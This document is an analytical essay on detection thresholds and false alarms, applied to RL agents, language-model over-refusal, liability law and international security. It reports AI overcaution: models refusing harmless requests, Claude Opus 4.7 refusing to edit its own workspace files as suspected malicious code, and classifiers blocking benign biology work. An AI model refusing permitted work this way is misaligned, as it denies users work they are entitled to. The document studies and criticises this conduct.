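1. **Vary L.** Train several agents with each penalty, say 10, 100 and 1,000, first against scripted partners with a fixed base rate of attack and then against one another. In a control version, a strike costs the same but gives no protection. If attacks increase with L there too, preemption isn't the reason.
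2. **Measure d′ and c.** Stop the learning and exploration, and test the agents on hostile and harmless partners that they have never met. The researcher should count attempted strikes, not hits. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks fired more, probably because aiming is hard to learn, and skill is not the same as suspicion.
3. **Force some encounters.** Make the agents hold back from a random sample of harmless partners while they continue to learn. A second group gets the same amount of extra training without the forced encounters.
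4. **Change the partners.** Move the agents to a population with fewer attackers, let them continue learning, and compare them with agents trained there from the start.

If an agent only follows its rewards, each tenfold increase in L should lower c by about 2.3/d′ (1.5 in the company's example) and leave d′ unchanged. A tenfold drop in the base rate should eventually raise c by about the same amount. Agents trained with larger penalties also need to be tested on more attackers. At the best cut-off for an L of 1,000, the agent would miss only about 3 in 1,000 attackers, so a test with 100 attackers would often record no misses.

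| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| c falls as calculated and d′ doesn't change | The agent is following its rewards |
| c is lower than calculated, but rises after forced encounters | The agent had stopped learning about those it struck |
| c is as calculated with scripted partners, but lower when agents train together | The agents learned from one another's attacks |
| c stays low among safer partners, even after more training | The suspicion has become a lasting bias |

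### Remedies and their side effects

**Penalizing harm to others.** The developer can add the victim's loss to the agent's penalty for a false alarm, which raised the threshold for striking from 1 to 34 per cent in the example. This requires knowing which victims were harmless, which is easy in a simulation but hard outside one. A simpler rule penalizes every strike, including those in self-defence. With an L of 100, a penalty of 50 per strike raises the threshold to about 50 per cent, and with a penalty of 100 the agent never strikes, even when it is certain that the other agent will attack. Other agents could exploit this passivity. In one Melting Pot scenario, an aggressor visits a group that has divided its territory fairly, and a group that has forgotten how to defend itself does much worse.

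With **guaranteed exploration**, the agent spares a small random share of the strangers it would normally strike. If the company did this with 1 per cent of the newcomers it would have cut off, its average cost would rise by about 2 per cent. If a missed attack cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the same policy would raise the average cost by about 20 per cent. Exploration therefore raises the average cost most where the hot stove effect is strongest, so it is better to do most of it in simulation.

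Ordinary random exploration may not show a learner that a neighbour is peaceful. Seeing this may take twenty steps in a row without firing, and a learner that picks a random action on one step in ten will almost never hold its fire that long. The developer should therefore randomise whole encounters rather than single steps. The random choices also need to stay private, because a hostile agent that knew when it was part of an experiment could behave well just for that encounter. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) shows that information linked to an agent's exploration can create a lasting bias in what it learns.

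Slower learning also weakens the hot stove effect, because one bad experience then counts for less. But Denrell and March point out that slow learners persist longer with options that really are bad. A slow-learning agent would therefore suffer more attacks before responding to them.

Training with many kinds of partner should stop an agent from assuming that everyone behaves like one population. But very aggressive partners can make the other partners aggressive, and too many attackers can bias the agent towards seeing hostility, just as giving one class extra weight in the training data biases a classifier towards that class. The developer should include hostile partners often enough for the agent to learn to recognise them, then finish training with a realistic proportion of them.

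The developer can train one component to predict whether a stranger will attack, keep the penalties out of its training, and let another component choose the action. This applies Elkan's advice about classifiers to agents.

In a second study, Eiser and colleagues split their network into a part that evaluated beans and a part that decided whether to eat them. The split alone didn't supply the missing feedback, and the bias against good beans remained until they also made the deciding part more willing to eat. The bias then practically disappeared, but 9 of the 19 runs ended in an early "death" because the network had eaten too many bad beans before it could tell them from good ones. None of the runs with less adventurous settings ended this way.

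The training data also need to record who started each fight, because a harmless stranger may hit back when struck. If the data record this only as an attack, the predictor will learn that harmless strangers are dangerous, and its predictions will look well calibrated as long as the agent keeps striking strangers first. The predictor should instead learn from encounters in which the agent held back, including those in which it did so at random.

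## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that look similar, which is called over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked a model they had trained how to blow up a balloon. It declined to explain anything that might cause harm and advised caution when handling balloons.

If a model refuses a harmless request because the user might be planning to hurt someone, the refusal is a false alarm about hostility, since the possible victims are among those the model protects. The model may have learned to infer malice from weak evidence, like an agent trained with a large penalty for being attacked. But a model can also refuse a harmless request without suspecting anyone of malice.

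| Possible cause | Why the model refuses | What its refusals should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold for malice | A small chance that the user means harm is enough | Evidence about the user's purpose |
| Poor discrimination | It can't tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones | Very little, since it treats both kinds alike |
| Surface words | The request contains a word such as "kill" | The word, whatever it means there |
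| Rule about content | The developer has ruled out the topic for everyone | The topic |

The causes can overlap. A model that relies on surface words will also discriminate poorly, for example.

### The tests that defined the problem

*XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, introduced the first widely used test of whether models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, with unsafe prompts for contrast. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to certain words and phrases. System prompts changed the refusals, but not consistently.

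OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, contains 80,000 prompts meant to be harmless. A language model generated them from harmful ones, and other models checked them. Researchers mostly use a subset of 1,319 that even strong models tend to refuse, so refusal rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use. Some of these prompts may not be harmless, because models did the labelling. OR-Bench also includes a set of harmful prompts.

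### How training produces needless refusals

The standard way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests is to train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues did this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), using 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary ones. Two of their three models then responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose above 20 per cent.

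Each training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also changes how likely it is to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. Lu and colleagues estimated this similarity from how each request would change the model's parameters. By this measure, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones remained similar to them throughout training, although the estimate used only 25 requests of each kind. The probability of refusing even an ordinary request, such as describing how a hurricane forms, temporarily rose to about 10 per cent.

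A model could learn to over-refuse by reasoning correctly from unrepresentative examples. Suppose "kill" appears in 10 per cent of harmful training requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. Many real users are programmers who want to kill a process, so the word might appear in 1 per cent of real harmless requests, which would reduce the ratio to 10. Suppose also that the training data has 1 harmful request for every 20 harmless ones, while the real figure is 1 for every 1,000. The model would then estimate an 83 per cent chance that a request containing "kill" is harmful, when the true chance is about 1 per cent. It would over-refuse even if it refused only requests it believed were more likely harmful than not.

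Training rewards can lower the threshold at which a language model refuses a request. Developers often train a model further with scores from human raters, or from a reward model that imitates them. If a harmful answer loses 20 points and a needless refusal loses 1, the model scores best by refusing whenever the chance of harm is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If the raters penalise only harmful answers, it scores best by refusing whenever there is any chance of harm.

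In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based on whether its responses were harmful, alongside ordinary examples with helpful answers. Its refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 17 to 98 per cent. But it refused none of the school arithmetic problems and only 7 per cent of ordinary conversational requests, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

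Refusals are also repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, argue that models memorise the standard refusal phrases and overuse them. When the researchers raised the share of safety examples in a small model's training data from zero to 40 per cent, its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63 to 84 per cent. Since the model refused 63 per cent of safe prompts even without any safety examples, either it has some other problem too or the measurement is flawed.

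### Three attempts to reduce over-refusal

Three studies from 2026 tested training methods meant to reduce needless refusals. If a refusal counts as a "hostile" verdict, their published rates show whether each method improved sensitivity (d′) or only raised the criterion (c). Each pair of figures lists ordinary safety training first and the new method second.

| Method and model | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Harmless lookalikes refused | d′ | c |
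|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers, Llama 3 8B | 100% → 97% | 96% → 56% | 0.9 → 1.7 | −2.1 → −1.0 |
| Refusal triggers, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 99% | 90% → 75% | 1.3 → 1.5 | −1.9 → −1.4 |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% → 81% | 28% → 17% | 1.2 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5 7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% | 1.2 → 2.1 | −1.0 → −0.5 |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama 3 8B | 93% → 91% | 41% → 15% | 1.7 → 2.4 | −0.6 → −0.2 |
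| Reasons only, Llama 3.1 8B | 98% → 96% | 60% → 35% | 1.8 → 2.1 | −1.2 → −0.7 |
| Reasons only, Mistral 7B | 99.5% → 95% | 48% → 24% | 2.6 → 2.4 | −1.3 → −0.5 |

The studies used different test prompts, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

**Refusal triggers**

Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it and retrieve documents "legally and securely". Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4 per cent of these edited requests. After training on a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, it refused 71 per cent. It refused 45 per cent when GPT-4o rewrote the edited requests to be less like the originals.

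Training the model to answer 248 of the leftovers, in place of about 22,000 ordinary examples, cut its refusals of school arithmetic problems from 96 to 1 per cent. Refusals of ordinary conversational requests fell from 57 to 21 per cent, still well above the 5 per cent before safety training.

The criterion clearly rose. Sensitivity (d′) probably rose too, but the test in the table has only 100 prompts of each kind, too few to be sure. On larger, unmatched sets of harmful and harmless prompts, d′ rose by 1.3 to 1.9 in three comparisons. Before the rise it was zero or slightly negative, so the models were refusing harmless lookalikes at least as often as openly harmful requests.

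Training examples close to the original harmful requests worked best. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites instead, the model refused slightly more harmful requests but more than twice as many conversational ones. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But sensitivity also fell, from about 2.2 to between 1.5 and 1.7, so the close examples made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as shifting its criterion for refusal.

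Contrastive refinement gives the best evidence of improved sensitivity. Lu and colleagues added a stage before the usual safety training that pushed the model's internal activations for 500 harmful requests away from those for the 250 safe XSTest prompts. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.7 to 0.9 in all three models. The criterion did not change in the smallest model, so its whole improvement came from better distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones.

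Adding the XSTest prompts to the ordinary training data raised d′ by 0.5 in one model and made little difference in the other two. Contrastive refinement lowered scores on several knowledge tests. For the two larger models, a language model that compared answers also rated those from ordinary safety training slightly better than those from contrastive refinement.

**Training on reasons** removes the stock statement from a typical refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that," and keeps the explanation of the danger. After training on 256 responses edited this way, Kim and Kim's models refused far fewer harmless requests.

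Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statement stops models from telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but their main results mostly show a change of criterion. Without the statement, sensitivity rose somewhat in Llama but showed no sign of rising in Mistral, where a small apparent fall could be due to rounding in the published rates. A second experiment, which put a few example responses in the prompt instead of training on them, gives stronger evidence of better sensitivity. Leaving out the statement there raised d′ by about 0.5 in Llama and 0.6 in Mistral.

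They also showed that a stock opening can make a model answer fewer safe requests even when the opening isn't a refusal. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" cut the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 71 to 44 per cent. In another experiment, they added the refusal statement only to training responses about requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless requests containing it that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent. But the model also answered fewer requests about money whichever word they chose, so the effect was not entirely specific to that word.

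The main results of all three studies come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Kim and Kim saw the same trend at other model sizes, but tested no model above 80 billion parameters. The studies show how over-refusal can arise, but the most capable models may refuse harmless requests for other reasons.

### Whether the models suspect the user

In the small models, reliance on surface words and poor discrimination between harmful and harmless requests explain over-refusal better than suspicion does. A request to open a cabinet "legally" would somewhat reassure someone who suspected burglars, and such a person would see no malice in school arithmetic. Kim and Kim also checked by hand which words most influenced Llama's response to 79 safe XSTest prompts. After ordinary safety training, the most influential words were risky ones in 61 per cent of cases and uninformative ones in another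 30 per cent. After training on reasons alone, they were relevant to the prompt's meaning in all but one case.

The most direct sign of suspicion comes from preparations for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook files in its own workspace for third-party code that might be malicious, refused to edit them, and made no progress. *1GC-7RC* doesn't report how often this happened, and a model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one.

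In *RefusalBench* (2026), Opus 4.7 refused 92 per cent of the time on 12 benign biology research prompts, each run five times, and 100 per cent of the time on borderline ones. The details of a request can't be making much difference when refusals are this uniform. Either a rule about content or extreme suspicion of anyone asking about biology would produce this result.

Three other models, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro, refused at most 1 per cent of the time across all the prompts. When the same prompts were framed differently, Nova Pro refused 87 per cent of the time. A shift in its criterion, c, explains this more easily than a change in its knowledge of biology. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts also mostly affect c.

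Neither result shows that the models gave a higher probability that the user meant harm. To test this, a tester could write several versions of each request, separately varying the risky word, the evidence about the user's purpose and the danger of the information. The tester would also ask the model how likely the user is to mean harm. If the model refuses while giving a low and accurate probability, it has a low threshold for refusing or is following a rule. Evidence of an innocent purpose should reduce refusals if the model has a low threshold, but not if it is following a rule.

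### Current refusal rates

Developers' own figures can differ greatly from those of outside tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of harmless requests in a test of single messages. The 92 per cent refusal rate for Opus 4.7 on benign biology prompts is more than a thousand times higher. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of test. The biology prompts were chosen because they might look dangerous, which few requests in a broad sample of harmless ones do.

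Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, gave these results in 2026:

| Model | Test conditions | Result for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | Cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code | More refusals than Sonnet 4.6, but also much more reliable refusal of malicious requests |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Prompts on usage policy, wellbeing and bias | Very low refusal rates |
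| Claude Opus 5, July | Single messages | Among the lowest refusal rates of recent models |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Separate safeguards that screen requests | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5 |

Anthropic's result for Sonnet 5 looks like a lower criterion for refusing, since refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose. The model's sensitivity may also have changed, but only the exact rates could show whether it did.

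These results can't be compared directly. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai website's system prompt than without it, so a rate measured without the prompt may not apply to the website. Test conditions matter even more for Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos but has stricter safeguards. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so a low refusal rate in those tests doesn't show how often Fable's safeguards stop a harmless request.

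### Alternatives to refusing

A model has options between a full answer and a refusal. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which trains the model based on the safety of its response instead of teaching it which requests to answer and which to refuse. Training penalises unsafe content, more heavily when the possible harm is worse, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. The model might explain a general principle but leave out the dangerous details, or say why it can't help and suggest something safer.

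A model that can give partial answers can handle both harmless and malicious users better than one that can only answer fully or refuse. Suppose a full answer to a malicious user does 100 units of harm and refusing a harmless user does 1. If those are the only options, the model should refuse when the chance of malice is above about 1 per cent. Now add a partial answer that does 0.2 units of harm if the user is harmless and 5 if the user is malicious. The model should then answer fully below about 0.2 per cent, partially from there up to about 14 per cent, and refuse above that. Many harmless users who would have been refused now get a partial answer, although some who would have got a full answer also get a partial one.

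The method works only if the dangerous part of an answer can be removed. A model can easily explain how vaccines work without giving a laboratory protocol, but for some requests the useful and dangerous parts are the same. The model also still needs good judgement, now about what someone could do with the answer.

A clarifying question helps when a request is ambiguous. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill something can easily explain that they mean a process. The question helps less against attackers, who can give the same innocent explanation. Users also tire of a model that asks too often.

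When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that flag requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Anthropic set the classifiers conservatively and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. It expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, counting both correct detections and false alarms.

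A false alarm does less harm when the request goes to another model, because the user still gets an answer, often a good one. The harm is not negligible, though. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the programmer paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. According to paddo, users complained in July that Fable 5 had got worse, when a classifier was actually passing their hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Telling users which model answered would avoid that confusion.

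### How many false refusals are worth accepting

The best argument for a low threshold for refusal is that in a few fields a single miss could be catastrophic. Suppose an answer about a dangerous pathogen could contribute to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. If 1 in 10 million people who ask would attempt an attack, and 1 in 1,000 of those attempts would succeed only because of the answer, the expected harm is $100 per answer. Refusing would then be right unless the answer was worth more than $100 to the average user. A user's willingness to take the risk isn't enough to justify answering, because the victims would mostly be third parties.

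The result depends heavily on how much the answer adds to what an attacker could do without it. If 1 attacker in 100,000 succeeded because of the answer, the expected harm would be only 1 dollar, and many refusals would do more harm than good. Developers who cite a catastrophe should therefore also estimate how much their model adds to the risk.

Anthropic has openly chosen to accept more false alarms. Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, so the company kept a wider safety margin while it worked on its classifiers, which it knew would block some benign uses. Better classifiers should allow a narrower margin later.

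False alarms mostly burden users with legitimate needs. The safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a biologist's ordinary questions may trigger them every day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a very broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Some affected users work on vaccines or software security, so turning them away can leave people less safe.

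In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If Anthropic judged the change safe, most of the earlier blocks were not justified, at least once better methods were available. The 85 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether the classifiers had become more accurate or Anthropic had only raised the threshold for blocking.

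Developers can also gather better evidence about who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Attackers should make up a much smaller share of verified users, which justifies answering requests that would be too risky to answer from a stranger. But students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify, and those who don't qualify will still face the stricter safeguards.

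## Changing what the errors cost and who pays for them

When Claude Fable's safeguards wrongly block a biologist's question, the biologist loses the answer, while Anthropic may lose some goodwill. A judge that counts only its own losses will often set a threshold that is wrong for everyone else. The law can make the judge pay for more of the harm its errors cause. The judge, or whoever designs its surroundings, can also make the errors less harmful.

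### Private and social thresholds

So far a false alarm has cost the company 1 unit in lost business. Suppose it also costs the wrongly accused newcomer 19 units. A false alarm then costs 20 units in all, and the threshold formula gives 20/120, or about 17 per cent, instead of 1 per cent.

If the company keeps its private threshold, then of every 1,000 newcomers it cuts off 384 harmless ones, and the total cost is 7.9 units per encounter. With a threshold of 17 per cent, it would cut off only 11 harmless newcomers, and the total would be 1.8. Admitting everyone would cost 2.0, so the policy that suits the company best is about four times as costly as no screening. But the company has no reason to change, because at the higher threshold it would catch only 4 of the 20 attackers instead of 18, and its own costs would rise from 0.60 to 1.57 per encounter.

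The opposite happens when a missed threat also harms people other than the judge. Suppose a missed attack costs the company 10 units and its customers, whose data the attacker steals, another 90, while a false alarm costs only the company 1 unit. The company then sets its threshold at 9 per cent, when 1 per cent would be best for everyone. The total cost rises from 0.60 to 1.28 per encounter, as it did when the company underestimated the cost of a miss tenfold.

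A company that pays only part of the cost of each error can still choose the right threshold. If it pays 1 of the 20 units that a false alarm costs and 5 of the 100 that a miss costs, it will choose 17 per cent, just as it would if it paid in full, because only the ratio of the costs matters. A regulator who wants a judge to pay for one kind of error should therefore check who pays for the other.

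### Liability and reasonable belief

The simplest remedy is to make the company compensate every harmless newcomer it cuts off. It then bears the full cost of 20 units and chooses 17 per cent of its own accord. In practice, many victims never claim, and the table leaves out legal fees.

| Wrongly accused newcomers who collect 19 units | Company's threshold | Harmless agents cut off, of 980 | Attackers caught, of 20 | Total cost per encounter |
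|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 384 | 18 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.8% | 159 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Half | 9.5% | 32 | 7 | 1.9 |
| All | 17% | 11 | 4 | 1.8 |

Compensation removes most of the waste even when only some victims receive it. If only half of the victims claim, a court could double the award, which would restore the 17 per cent threshold.

Attackers can also claim to be harmless, and the company often can't prove otherwise. If it had to pay everyone it cut off, its threshold would rise only a little further, to 20 per cent, but it would also be paying attackers for trying, which is the larger problem.

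The law of self-defence is more lenient towards mistakes. In most American states, people who use force against someone harmless have a defence if they reasonably believed the force was necessary. Under a similar rule, the company would compensate harmless newcomers it cut off only if their probability of hostility was below 17 per cent. It would choose the same threshold as under full compensation, but the 11 harmless newcomers it still cut off would get nothing. The court would also have to establish the right threshold and what evidence the company had, whereas under full compensation it needs to know only the victim's loss.

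Requiring beliefs to be reasonable also limits inflated beliefs. Someone who sincerely thinks a stranger is 86 per cent likely to attack, when the evidence supports 6 per cent, has an honest but unreasonable belief.

The threat of punishment may do little to restrain someone who expects to die in the next few seconds. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares two armed states with a policeman in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon. He thinks this predicament can explain many shootings of innocent people, though he gives no figures and allows that racism may play a part. If he is right, cover and distance might prevent shootings that the threat of a trial would not, because they make it safer for the officer to wait.

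### How much proof a court should require

American civil courts usually require the claimant's case to be more likely true than not, which makes sense if wrongly finding for the claimant is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means a 95 per cent probability of guilt, it implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that the civil standard of proof should be a ratio between two probabilities instead of a fixed 50 per cent. One reason is that a claimant who must prove two independent facts, each 60 per cent likely, has only a 36 per cent chance of being right about both, and so would lose under a strict 50 per cent rule.

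Kaplow's more basic objection, in *Burden of Proof* (2012), is that a court that punishes past acts can't undo them, so the main benefit of its rulings is their effect on what people do next. Weaker proof requirements deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. For example, doctors who fear mistaken malpractice rulings may avoid high-risk patients.

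To find the best standard of proof, Kaplow considers lowering it slightly. This raises the expected penalty for both harmful and harmless acts, so some people who were only just willing to act now hold back. The gain to society is the harm that the deterred wrongdoers would have done, minus whatever they would have got out of it. The loss is what the discouraged innocents would have gained. The standard should fall until the gain from lowering it further no longer exceeds the loss. A court should therefore accept weaker evidence when the harmful acts are more serious or easier to deter, and demand stronger evidence when more useful acts resemble them.

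None of these quantities is the probability that the defendant did it. Kaplow concludes that the usual standards have almost nothing to do with the best one. He doesn't say whether they are too strict or too lax, and notes that the evidence needed to answer that is not readily available.

His analysis also shows that a stricter standard of proof can lead to more wrongful punishments. Suppose 1,000 people could each gain between 0 and 20 units from a harmless act, spread evenly, and the penalty for a wrongful finding is 100 units. If courts wrongly punish 15 per cent of such acts, the expected penalty is 15 units. Only the 250 people who would gain more than that go ahead, and courts punish about 38 of them. If a stricter standard cuts the error rate to 10 per cent, 500 people go ahead and courts punish 50. The stricter standard therefore results in more wrongful punishments, but it also allows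 250 more people to do something useful and harmless. This makes the number of wrongful findings a poor measure of how well a court performs, much as the share of false alarms is a poor measure of a detector.

Decisions about future conduct are different because an official who refuses a licence stops the act itself. The best threshold therefore depends on the probability of harm and on how bad each error would be, as it does for the software agent. Kaplow notes that regulators already reason this way about new drugs.

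The company's decision is partly of each kind, because cutting off a newcomer stops an attack and the policy also affects who turns up. At the 1 per cent threshold, a harmless newcomer who gets no compensation has a 39 per cent chance of losing 19 units, an expected loss of about 7.4. Anyone who would gain less than that from doing business with the company has reason to stay away, and the total of 7.9 units per encounter doesn't include the gains they give up.

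### Making a miss less harmful

A judge can set a high threshold if a missed attack does little damage. In the original example, a false alarm costs 1 unit and hurts only the company. If backups let the company restore whatever an attacker destroys, and this cuts the cost of a miss from 100 units to 10, the threshold rises from 1 to 9 per cent. The company then cuts off about 35 harmless newcomers per 1,000 instead of 384. The average cost per newcomer falls from 0.60 units to 0.16, so the backups are worth buying if they cost less than about 0.45 units per newcomer.

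The company now admits 12 of the 20 attackers instead of 2, so it depends on the backups working. If the backups are useless, the average cost is 1.28, more than double what it was before. The company should test them before it raises the threshold.

Jervis applies the same reasoning to states. A state that can survive being cheated or attacked can wait to see what its rival does, and "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which Britain rejected.

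A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike has no need to launch on a doubtful warning, because it can still retaliate after an attack. For the same reason, its rival gains nothing by striking first. Jervis adds that protecting such a force costs far less than trying to destroy one. Missiles on submarines are especially useful because they are hard to find and are not the main weapon for hunting other submarines, so each side can add to its own without putting the other's at risk. Because forces that can survive a first strike reduce the reward for striking first, they also weaken the spiral in which fear leads to more fear.

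Jervis expects mistaken suspicion to be most common when attacking is easier than defending. Wars are then frequent and quick, so leaders more readily interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of aggression. Their beliefs about whether attacking is easier matter as much as whether it actually is. In 1914 most leaders thought that whoever moved first would win quickly. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

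Making defensive weapons look different from offensive ones also helps, because a peaceful state can then protect itself without alarming others. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply an army invading Russia, but also a Russian army invading its neighbours.

**Insurance** reduces the judge's share of the loss but not the total loss. If an insurer pays 90 of the 100 units, the company will raise its threshold to 9 per cent, as it would with backups, but each missed attack still does 100 units of damage. The average total cost is then the same as with backups that don't work. An insurer can counter this by requiring a certain standard of screening. Insurance is still valuable if a single attack would otherwise ruin the company, because a judge facing ruin may reject almost everyone.

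A guarantee can also stop people from acting out of fear of what others will do. Jervis discusses a plan to promise white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Many would have stayed if most others did, but in a mass departure the last to leave would get the least for their homes. By making it safe to leave late, the guarantee would have made people more willing to stay.

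### Making a false alarm less harmful

A reversible response reduces the loss from a false alarm. Suppose again that a false alarm causes a loss of 19 units for the newcomer and 1 for the company. Quick readmission after a human review would cut the newcomer's loss to 1 unit. The threshold in the table is based on everyone's losses and excludes the cost of running the measures.

| | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Harmless agents cut off, of 980 | Attackers admitted, of 20 | Total cost per encounter |
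|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 100 | 20 | 17% | 11 | 16 | 1.79 |
| Quick readmission | 100 | 2 | 2% | 226 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Backups | 10 | 20 | 67% | Fewer than 1 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 17% | 11 | 16 | 0.18 |

With backups alone, the company might as well stop screening, since admitting everyone would also cost 0.20. Quick readmission halves the total cost because the company catches more attackers, but it also cuts off twenty times as many harmless newcomers.

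A direct line of communication can correct a false alarm before anyone acts on it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If both sides agree on the line and test it in advance, messages sent over it are less likely to be missed than ordinary warnings. The other side may still lie, so the line helps most when the suspected attack is really an accident.

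### How these measures can backfire

If attacks do less damage, the judge may tolerate more of them, which may attract more attackers. Suppose the company's weaker screening raises the attackers' share from 2 to 10 per cent. With backups and a threshold adjusted to match, the company's average cost in the original example would be 0.43, still below the 0.60 without backups. But it would turn away 25 per cent of harmless newcomers, so they would lose much of the benefit.

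Jervis sees a similar risk among states. Even a perfectly safe state may look weak and invite further demands if it fails to respond to a rival's build-up. A state that is safe because it is powerful may also use its safety to exploit others. He thinks the best arrangement is for a state to suffer little damage when it is cheated but a great deal if cooperation breaks down for a long time. The company could copy this by asking newcomers for a deposit that they lose if they attack. The deposit would reduce the company's loss from a missed threat without making an attack cheaper for the attacker.

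Defences can also look like preparation for an attack. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. Egypt's air defences protected its forces when they attacked Israel in 1973. Between nuclear states, defending cities is more threatening than defending missile silos, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. A state that wants to reassure its rival should therefore protect its ability to retaliate and leave its cities exposed, though this policy is hard to explain to their residents.

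Judges may use reversible responses too freely. In the table, harmless newcomers as a group lose slightly more under quick readmission, about 226 units per 1,000 encounters in small delays, compared with 215 when the company cut off only 11 of them. If the delays fall repeatedly on the same people, or the review takes a month instead of an hour, the harm is no longer small and the low threshold is no longer justified. One safeguard is to end every suspension automatically unless someone finds new evidence. Charging the company for each delay would also discourage careless use.

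### Proposals and tests for AI agents

For agents that deal with strangers online, the most developed advice is about limiting the damage. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an agent on the open internet can't distinguish a clumsy partner from a hostile one. They cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which AI agents playing the hidden enemies won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

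One proposal is to treat every unfamiliar agent as untrusted. This need not mean treating it as hostile, because most of the controls are mild and apply to every agent. Each agent gets only the permissions it needs, with hard limits on how fast it can act and how many resources it can use. A person approves large commitments, and a cooling-off period allows time to cancel them. In one example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. With a cooling-off period, the buyer could still withdraw.

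Tight limits make an agent much less useful. Reid and colleagues also admit that it is hard to decide at what point automatic limits should take effect. Their report is a framework based on existing research, so it doesn't measure how much harm the controls would prevent.

Liability requires knowing whose agent did the damage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes linking agents to a person or company that the law can hold responsible, without necessarily making the name public. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to trace an agent after the event. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, into something the agent will read. The company that hosts the agent's language model then searches its logs from a short period around that time for the phrase, and finds the account the agent was using.

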